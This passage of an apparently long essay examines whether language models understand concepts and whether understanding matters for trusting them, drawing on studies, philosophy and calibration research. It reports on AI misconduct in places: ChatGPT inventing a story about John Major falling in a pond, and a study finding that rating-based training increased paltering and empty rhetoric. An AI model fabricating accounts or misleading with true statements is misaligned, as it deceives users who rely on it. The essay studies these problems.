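| Classify | Say whether two words form a slant rhyme | about 28% |
| Generate | Write an analogy about friendship that includes a given word | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku with a part missing | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classification so that guessing would score 1, which gave the published figure of 0.55. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves the other two figures as well, but the researchers say they scaled only the classification results. The failure rates are therefore high even without the doubling.

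In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then failed to write lines that fitted it. When asked, it recognised that its own words did not rhyme. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, no human would give this combination of answers.

The study's main weakness is that it did not measure how often people fail in the same way. The LessWrong critique points out that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Its guess is that people would fail less often than the models did, which seems likely for haikus but less likely for some of the other tasks. One task was to construct a game in which a player's equilibrium strategy uses an action with a specified probability, and plenty of economics students who can define such an equilibrium would struggle to do that. Another was to give an example that showed two psychological biases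 and avoided a third.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter keystone that required correct classifications as well as a correct definition, which improved the results only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A system that gets each question right nine times out of ten would get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so a system can fail this standard because it occasionally slips or because it has a strange idea of the concept.

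The failures also don't fit Bender and Koller's explanation very well. A haiku is defined by its syllables and a rhyme by its sounds. Both are matters of form, which Bender and Koller accepted that a model could learn from text. A model that fails at haikus therefore lacks something other than a connection between words and things.

In another test, each model produced either an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before answering), did so less than 2% of the time.

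However, o3-mini did badly on a broader version of the test, in which models wrote new questions, answered them and graded the answers. Across nine models, the grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time. In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people, where one person's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It answered that the two were third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. The answer was right, because the brothers are the two people's great-grandfathers, so the two share great-great-grandparents, as third cousins do. But a single grading mistake of this kind does not show that Claude lacked a stable idea of what a cousin is.

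### Whether newer models have the same gaps

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. As before, each model produced examples and then judged them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they judged their own valid examples and 0.67 when they judged their own invalid ones. The average of the two, 0.78, is the same as the 2025 models' average on the corresponding test, converted to the same scale. The concepts and most of the models were different, so the equal averages don't prove that there was no progress, but the inconsistency had clearly not disappeared.

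The models also differed widely on a test in which they had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, low enough that it might have been guessing. A model may score low because it failed to recognise that no option was right, or because it rewrote the question badly and left a right answer in it.

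Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared how consistent models were with how many doctor-confirmed medical mistakes they reproduced. The more consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for each model's scores on ordinary benchmarks. Consistency is therefore poor evidence of understanding, since someone can be consistently wrong, like the person who thinks that a haiku's middle line has eight syllables.

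*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a different gap in GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. Both were good at judging whether a given answer was acceptable, but they left some out when they had to list the acceptable answers. On one kind of problem, the gap was 26 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 8 for Opus. Both models still had a large gap on code. People also recognise more than they can recall, for example when naming the countries in Africa, so the existence of a gap does not distinguish these models from people. The paper also tested the models with their reasoning switched off, though people would normally leave it on for a hard problem.

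Models can sometimes identify what a character knows but fail to apply it when predicting what the character will do, and a reminder can sometimes close part of this gap. For example, if a carton of milk in a story has gone sour and Anna takes it, unopened, to the till, a model may correctly answer that Anna does not know about the milk and then predict that she will complain about it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found an extreme case in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. It identified what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, when guessing between the two options would have given 50%. Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised its prediction accuracy to 63.2%.

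A score far below chance suggests that something was leading the model towards the wrong answer, much as shared words misled BERT. The model could have worked out the information in the reminder for itself, so part of the problem was a failure to use what it had. But 63.2% is still a poor score on a question with two options, and Saxena and colleagues warn that the improvement does not prove that the model already had all the knowledge it needed. They tested only fairly small models, so their figures are weak evidence about the leading ones. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), a study set in the computer game Minecraft, found that the leading models were rapidly getting better at applying general knowledge, and that working out what they needed to know was becoming the bigger problem.

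Some failures come from knowing a lot. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot definitions that the researchers had falsified. Every model missed the same 69 false definitions, 62 of which had structural faults, such as a missing piece. In about 78 other cases that the researchers singled out, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected. The researchers think the reasoning models filled in the missing part from their own knowledge. A human expert who reads quickly may do the same. This is a real fault in a proofreader, but it is odd to call it a lack of understanding.

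Other apparent failures come from errors in the tests. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts re-examine six physics benchmarks and found that benchmark errors accounted for 63% of the supposed model errors they audited. On the corrected questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90%. That figure counts a question as solved if at least one of four attempts is right, so a model with an even chance on each independent attempt would score about 94% (1 − 0.5⁴). The researchers accept that the average over single attempts is a better guide to reliability.

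Leading models in 2026 still had gaps between what they could explain and what they could do, but the gaps varied a lot between models and tasks. Bender and Koller's theory explains few of them. If a missing connection to the world were the cause, the gaps should not be larger when a model lists answers than when it judges them, or shrink once somebody gives it a reminder.

### Proofs and long tasks

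The record also includes successes that would have seemed out of reach in 2020. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described both in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

The conjecture concerns two quantities that mathematicians calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, they are:

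determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

The permanent and the determinant look almost the same, but there are quick ways to calculate the determinant of a large table. The proofs show that, over ordinary numbers, the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

In the same month, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859.

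Bender and Koller had said that the octopus's reply, "Cool idea, great job!", succeeded because A alone made sense of it. Nobody did this for the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. Both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument, so they could not pass just by sounding right. The models are also unlikely to have copied a proof, since nobody had published one. They must have combined ideas in a way that worked and that no person had found.

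AI systems can also complete long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, though by this measure a model still fails at half the tasks of that length. To complete a task that takes a person a day, a system has to notice when something has gone wrong and try something else.

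If understanding means being able to use information correctly in new cases, this is strong evidence that current models understand a good deal of mathematics and programming. It is much weaker evidence that they connect words with things, because a proof about permanents can be correct even if its author has never seen or touched anything, and Lean checks only form.

### Three responses to the record

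Critics can point out that events have refuted Bender and Koller's prediction about the sum. The general prediction is harder to refute, because Bender and Koller never said how sensitive a test had to be. If any failure on any test would confirm the prediction, it can't be wrong, but it also doesn't distinguish machines from people, since every mathematician fails some test too.

Defenders can correctly reply that the prediction covered only systems trained on text alone, as Bender and Koller said at the time. The models that write proofs have also learned from checked answers, human ratings and their own attempts. But anyone who relies on this reply can no longer use the 2020 argument to show that today's products do not understand.

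It also understates the role of pretraining. Training on checked answers needs some successful attempts to reinforce, and at the start the model can produce them only by using what it learned from predicting text. Later rounds may extend its abilities far beyond that. Nobody can tell from the finished proof how much each stage contributed.

Searle would have been unimpressed by either side. In 1980 he had already granted the machine perfect answers, and he made no prediction that a proof could contradict, so his view is consistent with any amount of progress since then, including none.

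People who once expected language models to fail can adopt Searle's position when the models succeed. That isn't dishonest, but they then have to stop using failures as evidence too. If a proof of VP ≠ VNP is not evidence of understanding because a machine could produce it without any, then a bad haiku is not evidence that understanding is missing, since on this view a machine without understanding could have written a good one.

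A better reason to treat failures and successes differently is that understanding a concept involves getting a wide range of cases right. A systematic failure on easy cases therefore counts against understanding, while success on a few hard ones does not establish it. Mancoridis and colleagues reason this way. But the argument assumes that understanding shows in behaviour, which Searle denied. It also applies only to systematic failures, since a mathematician who forgets to carry a one still understands addition.

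### The Fields medallists' statement

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement objecting to how AI companies were treating the subject. One of them, Terence Tao, posted it on his blog. Howlett (2026) noted in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that the statement came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics.

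According to the medallists' statement, which appears in Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields. But the medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is conceptual understanding and insight. They say that after somebody solved a famous problem, mathematicians used to give talks about the solution, simplify it and connect it to other work, until eventually a student could learn it from a textbook. They fear that a flood of rapid solutions will leave no time for this.

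The 25 mathematicians behind the statement want to protect the understanding of mathematicians and their students. They do not say whether the machine understands the problems it solves, so the statement does not support Searle. They even write of "AI-conceived ideas", which they think will never become fully alive unless people develop them. A brilliant recluse who published hundreds of proofs without explaining them would cause some of the same trouble.

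The medallists also write that solving a famous problem "has been a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods". In Mancoridis and colleagues' terms, it was a keystone, because no person could do it without insight. A machine's solution proves that the machine had insight only if machines have no other way to reach it, such as trying an enormous number of combinations of known methods. Mathematicians can find out by studying the proofs. If a proof contains a new idea that they can learn and use elsewhere, somebody or something had to come up with it.

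Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. His best example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills thousands of pages and took decades. No single mathematician can fully absorb the proof, yet mathematicians accept and use the theorem. If a community can understand something that none of its members fully grasps, the medallists' contrast between solving and understanding is less sharp than it looks. Supporters of the systems reply would also welcome the example.

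### Tests that each side could accept

Bender and Koller's original claim is still testable. Researchers could train a large model on text alone, without ratings or checked answers, and then give it problems about things invented after its training ended, such as a new device described in a page of instructions. They could also run the Java test properly by first removing every unit test and printed result from the code. For either experiment to be worthwhile, Bender and Koller would have to say in advance which score would change their minds. In 2020 they came close to doing so for translation, but then suggested another way to explain a success. Bender's more recent view, that people make meaning together in relationships, does not seem to allow any such test.

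Mancoridis and colleagues have a clearer standard. They would withdraw the charge of potemkin understanding if models that passed the keystone questions then used the concept correctly, or made only the mistakes that people make. To apply that standard, researchers would have to give the same tasks to people who had also defined the concepts correctly.

People who think that models understand should also say what evidence would count against their view. A fair candidate is failure on a task that is easy for people who can define the concept. The failure would have to persist when the model is allowed to reason, is reminded of what it knows and is graded against a corrected answer key. One or two such failures would show a gap in a particular model. If a model failed this way on most concepts, it would be hard to maintain that it understood them.

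Searle would not have accepted any behavioural test of understanding, and looking inside the machine may not help either. In the *Monadology*, the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk into it like a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that explained perception. Leibniz concluded that machines cannot perceive. Searle could not go that far, because he believed that brains are machines that understand. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a visitor to an enlarged brain would see only squirts of chemicals between nerve cells. Searle needed biologists to discover which of the brain's powers produce understanding, so that engineers could check whether a machine has them. Until they do, his view provides no way to test whether a machine understands, or to be sure that it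 does not.

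## Does a lack of understanding give a reason not to trust?

Many writers take it for granted that language models do not understand, and conclude that people should not rely on them. *Why we need to be careful with LLMs in medicine* says that the models' errors come from their fundamental nature, since they do not evaluate evidence, and that better data will not fix this. Bender and colleagues made the same step in passing in 2021. They imagined someone using a language model to look for tax avoidance advice, while knowing that its text was "synthetic and therefore not credible". Written out in full, the argument behind that "therefore" might be:

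1. The machine does not understand what it prints.
2. Nobody should rely on a source that does not understand what it says.
3. Therefore nobody should rely on the machine.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is false as it stands. People rely on thermometers and pocket calculators, which understand nothing, and Bender and Hanna approve of the automatic blood-pressure monitor. Keeping the conclusion requires a better premise. One candidate is that systems without understanding fail in unfamiliar cases. Another is that believing what you are told requires a speaker who means it and takes responsibility for it. Weizenbaum proposed a third in 1976, that computers should not make certain judgements however well they perform.

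### Searle's room is as accurate as a native speaker

Searle's argument can't supply a premise about accuracy. Since the room's answers are by stipulation as good as a native speaker's, you could trust them just as much. (You couldn't trust them more, since native speakers make mistakes too.)

Searle did not suggest that a machine's lack of understanding is a reason not to trust it. He wrote that his car and his adding machine understand nothing because "they are not in that line of business", but he was not advising people to stop using them. He thought that people who say a thermostat "perceives" a change in temperature are speaking metaphorically about a tool that serves their own purposes.

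The Chinese room gives no reason to trust a real machine either. Searle's room is accurate only because he supposed that it was, and the makers of a chatbot can't make it accurate that way.

### Four combinations

Understanding and reliability can occur separately, as four familiar cases show.

| | Usually right | Often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Understands** | Skilled doctor | Fluent swindler |
| **Does not understand** | Pocket calculator | Early chatbot |

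The swindler understands everything he tells his victims, and he could not deceive them so well if he didn't. The early chatbot neither understands nor can be trusted, and Fisher (2024) gives a good example in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It described a garden party in the summer of 1992, a misstep at the water's edge, and photographers who caught him climbing out with a good-natured smile. A month later, it answered the same question by saying that there was no record of any such incident. For anyone who thinks that ChatGPT understood the question, a broken calculator can serve as the example instead.

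The table shows that neither property guarantees the other, but they could still be related. Height and skill at basketball don't guarantee each other either, yet a coach who knows nothing else about two strangers will still pick the taller one. Understanding might likewise be a useful sign of reliability.

A defender of the inference could also object to the calculator example, because a calculator's designers understood arithmetic and can explain why it gives the right answer, whereas nobody wrote a language model's rules. The difference is real, but it concerns people's understanding of the machine rather than the machine's own. It also doesn't settle whether to trust the machine, since people had good reason to take aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

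### Unfamiliar cases

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the claim about unfamiliar cases a theoretical basis. It accepts that a language model's output often looks just like human judgement, but argues that the model produces it by following learned paths from one piece of text to the next. Human judgement also draws on perception, memory, a grasp of causes and a sense of one's own uncertainty, and experience can correct it when it is wrong. If that is right, a model and a doctor could agree on a thousand ordinary patients but disagree on an unusual one, and perhaps only the doctor would recognise that she didn't know enough to judge the case.

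A compass can point north for years without understanding what north is. *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge, 2025) uses this example to defend chatbots. The needle responds only to the earth's magnetic field, but this is a good enough guide to north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true. But the example also supports the worry about trusting chatbots. Near the magnetic pole or a large piece of iron, the needle still points somewhere, but not reliably north, and a traveller who knows nothing about magnetism will follow it anyway.

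The premise that a machine can't be trusted if it doesn't understand depends on what "understand" means. If it means using information correctly in new cases, the premise is true by definition, but someone still has to test the machine on new cases to show that it doesn't understand. Neither Searle's argument nor Bender and Koller's shows this, and tests of recent models give different results for different tasks. If "understand" has Searle's meaning, his own room is a counterexample, because it gives correct answers without understanding. If it means connecting words with things, the premise is an empirical claim, and the record of current models gives it little support. The inference looks convincing mainly when a writer shows that machines lack understanding in one sense and then warns about the consequences of lacking it in another.

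The premise would also justify less distrust than people usually want it to. Suppose a hospital has compared a machine with its radiologists on 10,000 ordinary chest X-rays, and the machine made half as many mistakes. If a philosopher then proved that the machine does not understand X-rays, the hospital would have no new reason to expect more mistakes on the next ordinary X-ray, because the machine understood just as little during the comparison. If all the patients in the comparison were adults, the hospital might have a reason to worry about X-rays of children, with or without the proof.

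Philosophers call the view behind this example reliabilism. Its best-known statement is by Alvin Goldman, who argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. Marchal, Chan and colleagues apply the view to AI in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), writing that a system can give justified outputs without understanding the truth or having any intentionality, provided it can reliably track the truth. All of them work at Google, which sells such systems, but the view is much older than language models and has to be judged on its merits.

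### Someone who answers for it

The X-ray example treats the machine as an instrument. People do not usually treat what they are told as an instrument reading, and *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) explains the difference by distinguishing mere sources from informants. A thermometer is a mere source, so we check whether it is calibrated, not whether it is honest. With an informant, we also ask whether she is sincere and in a position to know. We can challenge her, and it matters if she takes back what she said.

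*LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum post, points out that we have to defer to each other because most of what people tell us, including expert opinions and personal stories, is hard to verify. A patient who can't judge a diagnosis can still know that the doctor has put her name to it and could lose her licence for carelessness. A chatbot's sentence may look the same, but no one is accountable for it, which was the problem raised in the 2021 paper.

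Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, base a similar conclusion on a theory of assertion. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they argue that asserting something is an action, and that only a moral agent can give and evaluate reasons. Many people already think machines cannot be responsible for what they do, a problem philosophers call the responsibility gap. Sparrow et al. argue that, if so, machines cannot answer for what they appear to assert either.

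Bender and colleagues also warn that people may be held responsible for the machine's claims. They describe a similar case from 2017, in which a Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, machine translation turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. He had meant something by his post and could answer for it, but the police held him responsible for words he had not written.

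If machine output is not testimony, a reader can still have reason to believe it, just as we believe thermometers, which don't testify either. But the reason has to be of a different kind, such as a record of right answers or a person who has checked this one. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) similarly argues that a language model inherits the products of people's testimony but not their standing as speakers, but that a person or institution that takes up its output can add measurement, review and correction. If a hospital sends out a machine-written letter over a doctor's signature, the patient can hold someone responsible for what it says.

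The comparison with instruments has a weakness, however. A thermometer gives one kind of reading, which you can check against another thermometer. A chatbot will produce a sentence about anything, and its accuracy on French grammar doesn't show whether its advice about drug doses is reliable. Someone who can't treat the chatbot as an informant therefore needs a separate record of its accuracy for each kind of question. For many kinds nobody has such a record, and in those cases the lack of a speaker is a good reason for caution.

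*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a thesis on AI systems as testifiers, stresses that people have to decide which AI "pseudoexperts" to rely on, just as they have to decide which human experts to trust. But people choose among human experts partly by their licences and reputations, which are ways of holding the experts to account.

Accountability is also different from understanding. Someone who writes an anonymous letter may understand every word of it and answer to nobody. The manufacturer of a faulty calculator has to answer for it, although the calculator understands nothing. A machine that everyone agreed could understand might still have no licence that could be revoked and no money to pay damages. So if the complaint is that nobody answers for a chatbot's mistakes, the remedy is to make somebody answer for them, and both apply whether or not the chatbot understands.

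### Indifference to truth

A related charge is that language models "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of the word, which is talk by people who do not care whether what they say is true. Fisher gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. This differs from lying, because a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it.

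In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense. They distinguished a hard kind, which involves intending to mislead people about what one is up to, from a soft kind, which needs only indifference to the truth. A program without mental states could produce the soft kind. Their complaint is that nobody was trying to get the output right, even when it is right. This does not imply that the output is usually wrong. Frankfurt wrote that "bullshit need not be false", in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*.

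Fisher thinks they are broadly right, but she sees a problem with calling a program without a mind indifferent to the truth of what it says, because such a program may not say anything. Wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh" without anyone asking for silence. She therefore defines machine bullshit by procedure instead of attitude, so that a machine bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. Ordinary text prediction does this by default, but engineers could add a step that compares a draft answer with reliable sources before the user sees it.

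Fisher suspected that, between her two questions about John Major, ChatGPT had started checking its answers. Two answers are weak evidence for that, since chatbots often answer the same question differently, and OpenAI might have trained the model to doubt odd stories. But her definition makes the charge much easier to investigate. It also means the charge no longer depends on understanding, since a program that checked every sentence against an encyclopedia would escape it without understanding anything in Searle's sense.

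Routledge objects that bullshitters have an ulterior motive, as well as being indifferent to the truth. An actor rehearsing a part doesn't care whether the lines are true, yet nobody accuses actors of bullshitting. This is a fair point about the moral force of the word, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot, because it would be just as foolish to take the actor's lines for information.

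*Machine Bullshit* (2025) tried to measure models' indifference to truth with a new "Bullshit Index". It tested models on several sets of examples, including 2,400 scenarios involving 100 AI assistants. Training on human ratings made the problem significantly worse. Having a model reason step by step before answering increased empty rhetoric and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

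These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that indifference to truth simply follows from a lack of understanding. If the models never understood anything, training on human ratings can't have made them worse by taking their understanding away. The increase in indifference must have another cause, perhaps that raters reward answers that sound good. A high score on the index is a reason to trust one system less than another, but the claim that no language model understands is not, because it applies to all of them equally.

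### Weizenbaum and the machine therapist

Weizenbaum set out his objection in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. According to RAND's review of the book, *A Computer and Its Man*, it was meant to show that there are activities computers ought not to engage in and kinds of research that nobody ought to do. His objection does not depend on computers making mistakes or on the absence of a speaker.

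John McCarthy, who later defended the virtual mind reply to Searle, also reviewed the book and took its claim to be that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, denied this, quoting his own statement that he saw "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer might in principle attain. He claimed that a computer acquires its knowledge from a different kind of experience, so its intelligence must always be "alien" to ours in certain human affairs.

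Weizenbaum's example was psychotherapy, which people had proposed to automate. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with a machine therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what the patient loses. He compared the therapist with a surgeon, who has to treat a body as an object to cut into it, but who, if good, remembers that the patient is a whole person. Weizenbaum thought nobody should ever lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, and he feared that computer therapy would. He believed that the resulting idea of what it means to be human would be "prohibitively costly to human culture".

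This premise has an advantage over the other two, because no improvement in accuracy can refute it. But it is only a reason not to give a computer the job of therapist, and doesn't suggest that what the computer says is false. A patient could accept Weizenbaum's argument, refuse the machine's therapy, and still believe its warning that two of her medicines shouldn't be taken together.

The argument also relies on a prediction about how patients would come to see themselves, and Weizenbaum's reply gives no evidence for it. His secretary, who asked him to leave the room while she typed to ELIZA, does not seem to have felt like an object. He could answer that the danger lies in what a culture comes to accept over many years, which one afternoon with ELIZA could not show.

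Bender's objection to chatbots as search tools would likewise apply even if they were always right. She argued in 2024 that people who simply receive an answer lose the chance to refine their question, see how different sources bear on it, and learn where each source comes from. This is a real loss, at least for someone who wants to learn a subject. But a librarian, who does understand, would cause the same loss by always giving the right answer without showing any books.

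### Bender's criteria for using synthetic text

Bender does not rule out all use of a language model's output, and the lecture *ChatGP-why* (Bender, 2023) lists criteria for a good use. People can investigate whether a use meets each criterion without settling whether the model understands.

| Criterion | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Only the form of the language matters, or people can vet the content thoroughly and efficiently | How often the output is wrong and how easily someone can tell |
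| Its fluency would not mislead anyone | What readers assume |
| People can find and filter out biased or hateful content | The training text and the filters |
| The task does not call for originality | The risk of plagiarism |
| The model's makers used fair labour and no stolen data | The company's conduct |

For safe use, she also wanted clear documentation of the training data, thorough tests for the intended purpose on a version that will not change without notice, a label on the text, and a person or organisation accountable for it. She thought a few uses might qualify, such as conversation practice for language learners, characters in computer games, help with short emails, and finding a forgotten word from a description, where the user can check the suggestion in a dictionary. She still asked whether any of these were worth the environmental and social harm.

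An editor who hires a human writer follows much the same rules, even though the writer understands English. She checks the facts, watches for plagiarism and prejudice, pays properly, and makes sure somebody is responsible for the article.

Bender (2023), in *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, applied the criteria to medicine two months later. Some of her verdicts were:

| Use | Can verify accuracy | Can mitigate bias | Has time to do so |
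|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic transcription | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Describing test results | Yes | Yes | No |
| Machine translation | No | No | No |
| Diagnosis for patients | No | No | Left blank |
| Therapy by machine | No | No | Left blank |
| Searching a vetted database | Yes | Yes | Left blank |

Bender thinks the software understands nothing in any row of her table, so a lack of understanding can't explain why her verdicts differ. They differ because a doctor can compare a transcript with what she remembers saying, while a patient has no way to check a diagnosis. Bender and Weizenbaum both reject the machine therapist, but if someone found a way to verify its advice and remove its biases, only Weizenbaum's argument would still count against it.

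The claim about meaning has some bearing on the first criterion. Bender wants people to vet the content thoroughly, whereas an employer who has checked an assistant's work for a year usually starts to check only samples. She could say that if nobody meant the text, there is no competent and careful author whose next page will probably be as good as the last. But factories also check samples of what their machines make, without needing to believe the machines are careful. A good record can justify sampling for a machine too, as long as the task and the machine stay the same.

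Bender has another reason for strict checking. In the September lecture she called a search tool that is right 95% of the time "arguably more dangerous" than one that is right 70% of the time. A calculation with invented figures shows how this could be true. Out of 1,000 answers, the worse tool gets 300 wrong. If its users are suspicious enough to check every answer and they catch nine errors in ten, 30 errors get through. The better tool gets only 50 wrong, but its users are less suspicious and check one answer in ten. They catch four or five errors, and about 45 get through. The result depends on how much people check, and it would be the same if a human assistant had given the 1,000 answers.

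### Predicting where a speaker will fail

A better defence of the inference concerns what people can conclude from a right answer. When a doctor correctly explains why a child's rash is not measles, the parent can be fairly sure that she would also recognise measles if she saw it. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* describes the assumptions behind this trust. Patients assume that their doctor has touched a body before, and has learned from years of practice as well as from books. They also know roughly how a doctor can go wrong. She may be tired, or the problem may be outside her speciality, and then they can ask for a second opinion.

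If a machine does not understand as people do, one right answer may be much weaker evidence that the next will be right, as Mancoridis and colleagues argued about exams. A machine might explain measles perfectly and then miss a case that no doctor would miss, and the user would not know when to ask for a second opinion.

On this account, when a machine lacks understanding, people can't rely on a shortcut they normally use to decide whom to believe about things they can't check. This is not evidence that the machine's next answer is wrong, but it is a reason to withhold trust where nobody has tested the machine. It matters most for systems that write well, because good writing tempts people to use the shortcut.

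But the shortcut works only if the machine goes wrong where a person would. It would work perfectly on Searle's room, which makes only a native speaker's mistakes, but not on a machine that understood a great deal in the alien way Weizenbaum described.

People can also learn where something fails without thinking that it understands. Sailors learned to keep iron away from a compass long before physicists had a good theory of magnetism, but they could do so because a compass behaves the same way from one voyage to the next. This is why Bender's demand for a version that does not change behind the scenes is important. Someone who learned in October 2023 that ChatGPT would invent a story about John Major on request knew something useful about its limits, but it may no longer have been true by November.

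## What shows when machine output can be relied on

In 2021 Bender and colleagues warned that people credit fluent machine text with meaning it doesn't have, and may be harmed by relying on it. Researchers can test this without settling what the machine understands, by showing people machine output and checking whether they notice errors.

### How well readers judge fluent answers

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) uses machine translation as its example. Older systems often produced broken sentences, which at least gave readers a reason to be careful. Bender and colleagues cite research indicating that as the output became more fluent, people's impression of its faithfulness also changed.

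Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man over a "good morning" post after translation software turned the greeting into a plausible threat. Nothing in the translation showed readers who knew no Arabic that it was wrong, but anyone who could read the original would have seen the mistake at once. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) suggests that longer passages could be even more misleading, because a language model makes its sentences fit together, which removes oddities that might alert a reader.

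One arrest doesn't show how often readers misjudge machine output. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured this with 301 native English speakers in the United States. Each participant saw a language model's answers to 40 questions, usually with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

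The researchers also recorded the model's own confidence, which the participants never saw. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and took the probability it assigned to "true".

One way to test confidence ratings is to pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and check how often the right one was rated higher. Random guessing would score 50%. The models' own confidence scored about 75% for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, and 78% for GPT-4o. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% to 60%. The explanations conveyed very little of the useful information in the models' internal numbers about which answers were doubtful.

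In a second experiment, people trusted the models' longer explanations more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when the model gave only its answer and its level of confidence.

Participants also thought the multiple-choice answers were more accurate than they were. This finding is weaker, because the researchers had deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM2 50%. Someone used to easier questions could reasonably have expected better. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

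The study supports the 2021 warning about readers, but it doesn't show that the problem is specific to machines. It included no explanations written by people, and most participants knew little about the academic subjects, so they might have done just as badly with a confident human expert. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

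Steyvers and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When the model's wording happened to match its internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" came with a low probability and "I am sure" with a high one, people were better at judging whether its answers were right. Their own answers to the questions didn't improve, since knowing that an answer is probably wrong doesn't tell you which one is right.

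### Calibration

The phrase "I am not sure" in a model's answer is useful only if answers with it are wrong more often than answers without it. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of being right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It is 90% confident in 60 of them and gets 48 right, which is 80%. It is 50% confident in the other 40 and gets 20 right, which is 50%. The error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

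A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. A model that gets three-quarters of its answers right and says "75%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses the term discrimination for the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence. In the research it reviews, models mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 for discrimination on realistic factual questions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those scores are too low to filter out errors without losing many right answers. In the paper's example, a model that discards its least confident answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% also loses more than half of its right answers.

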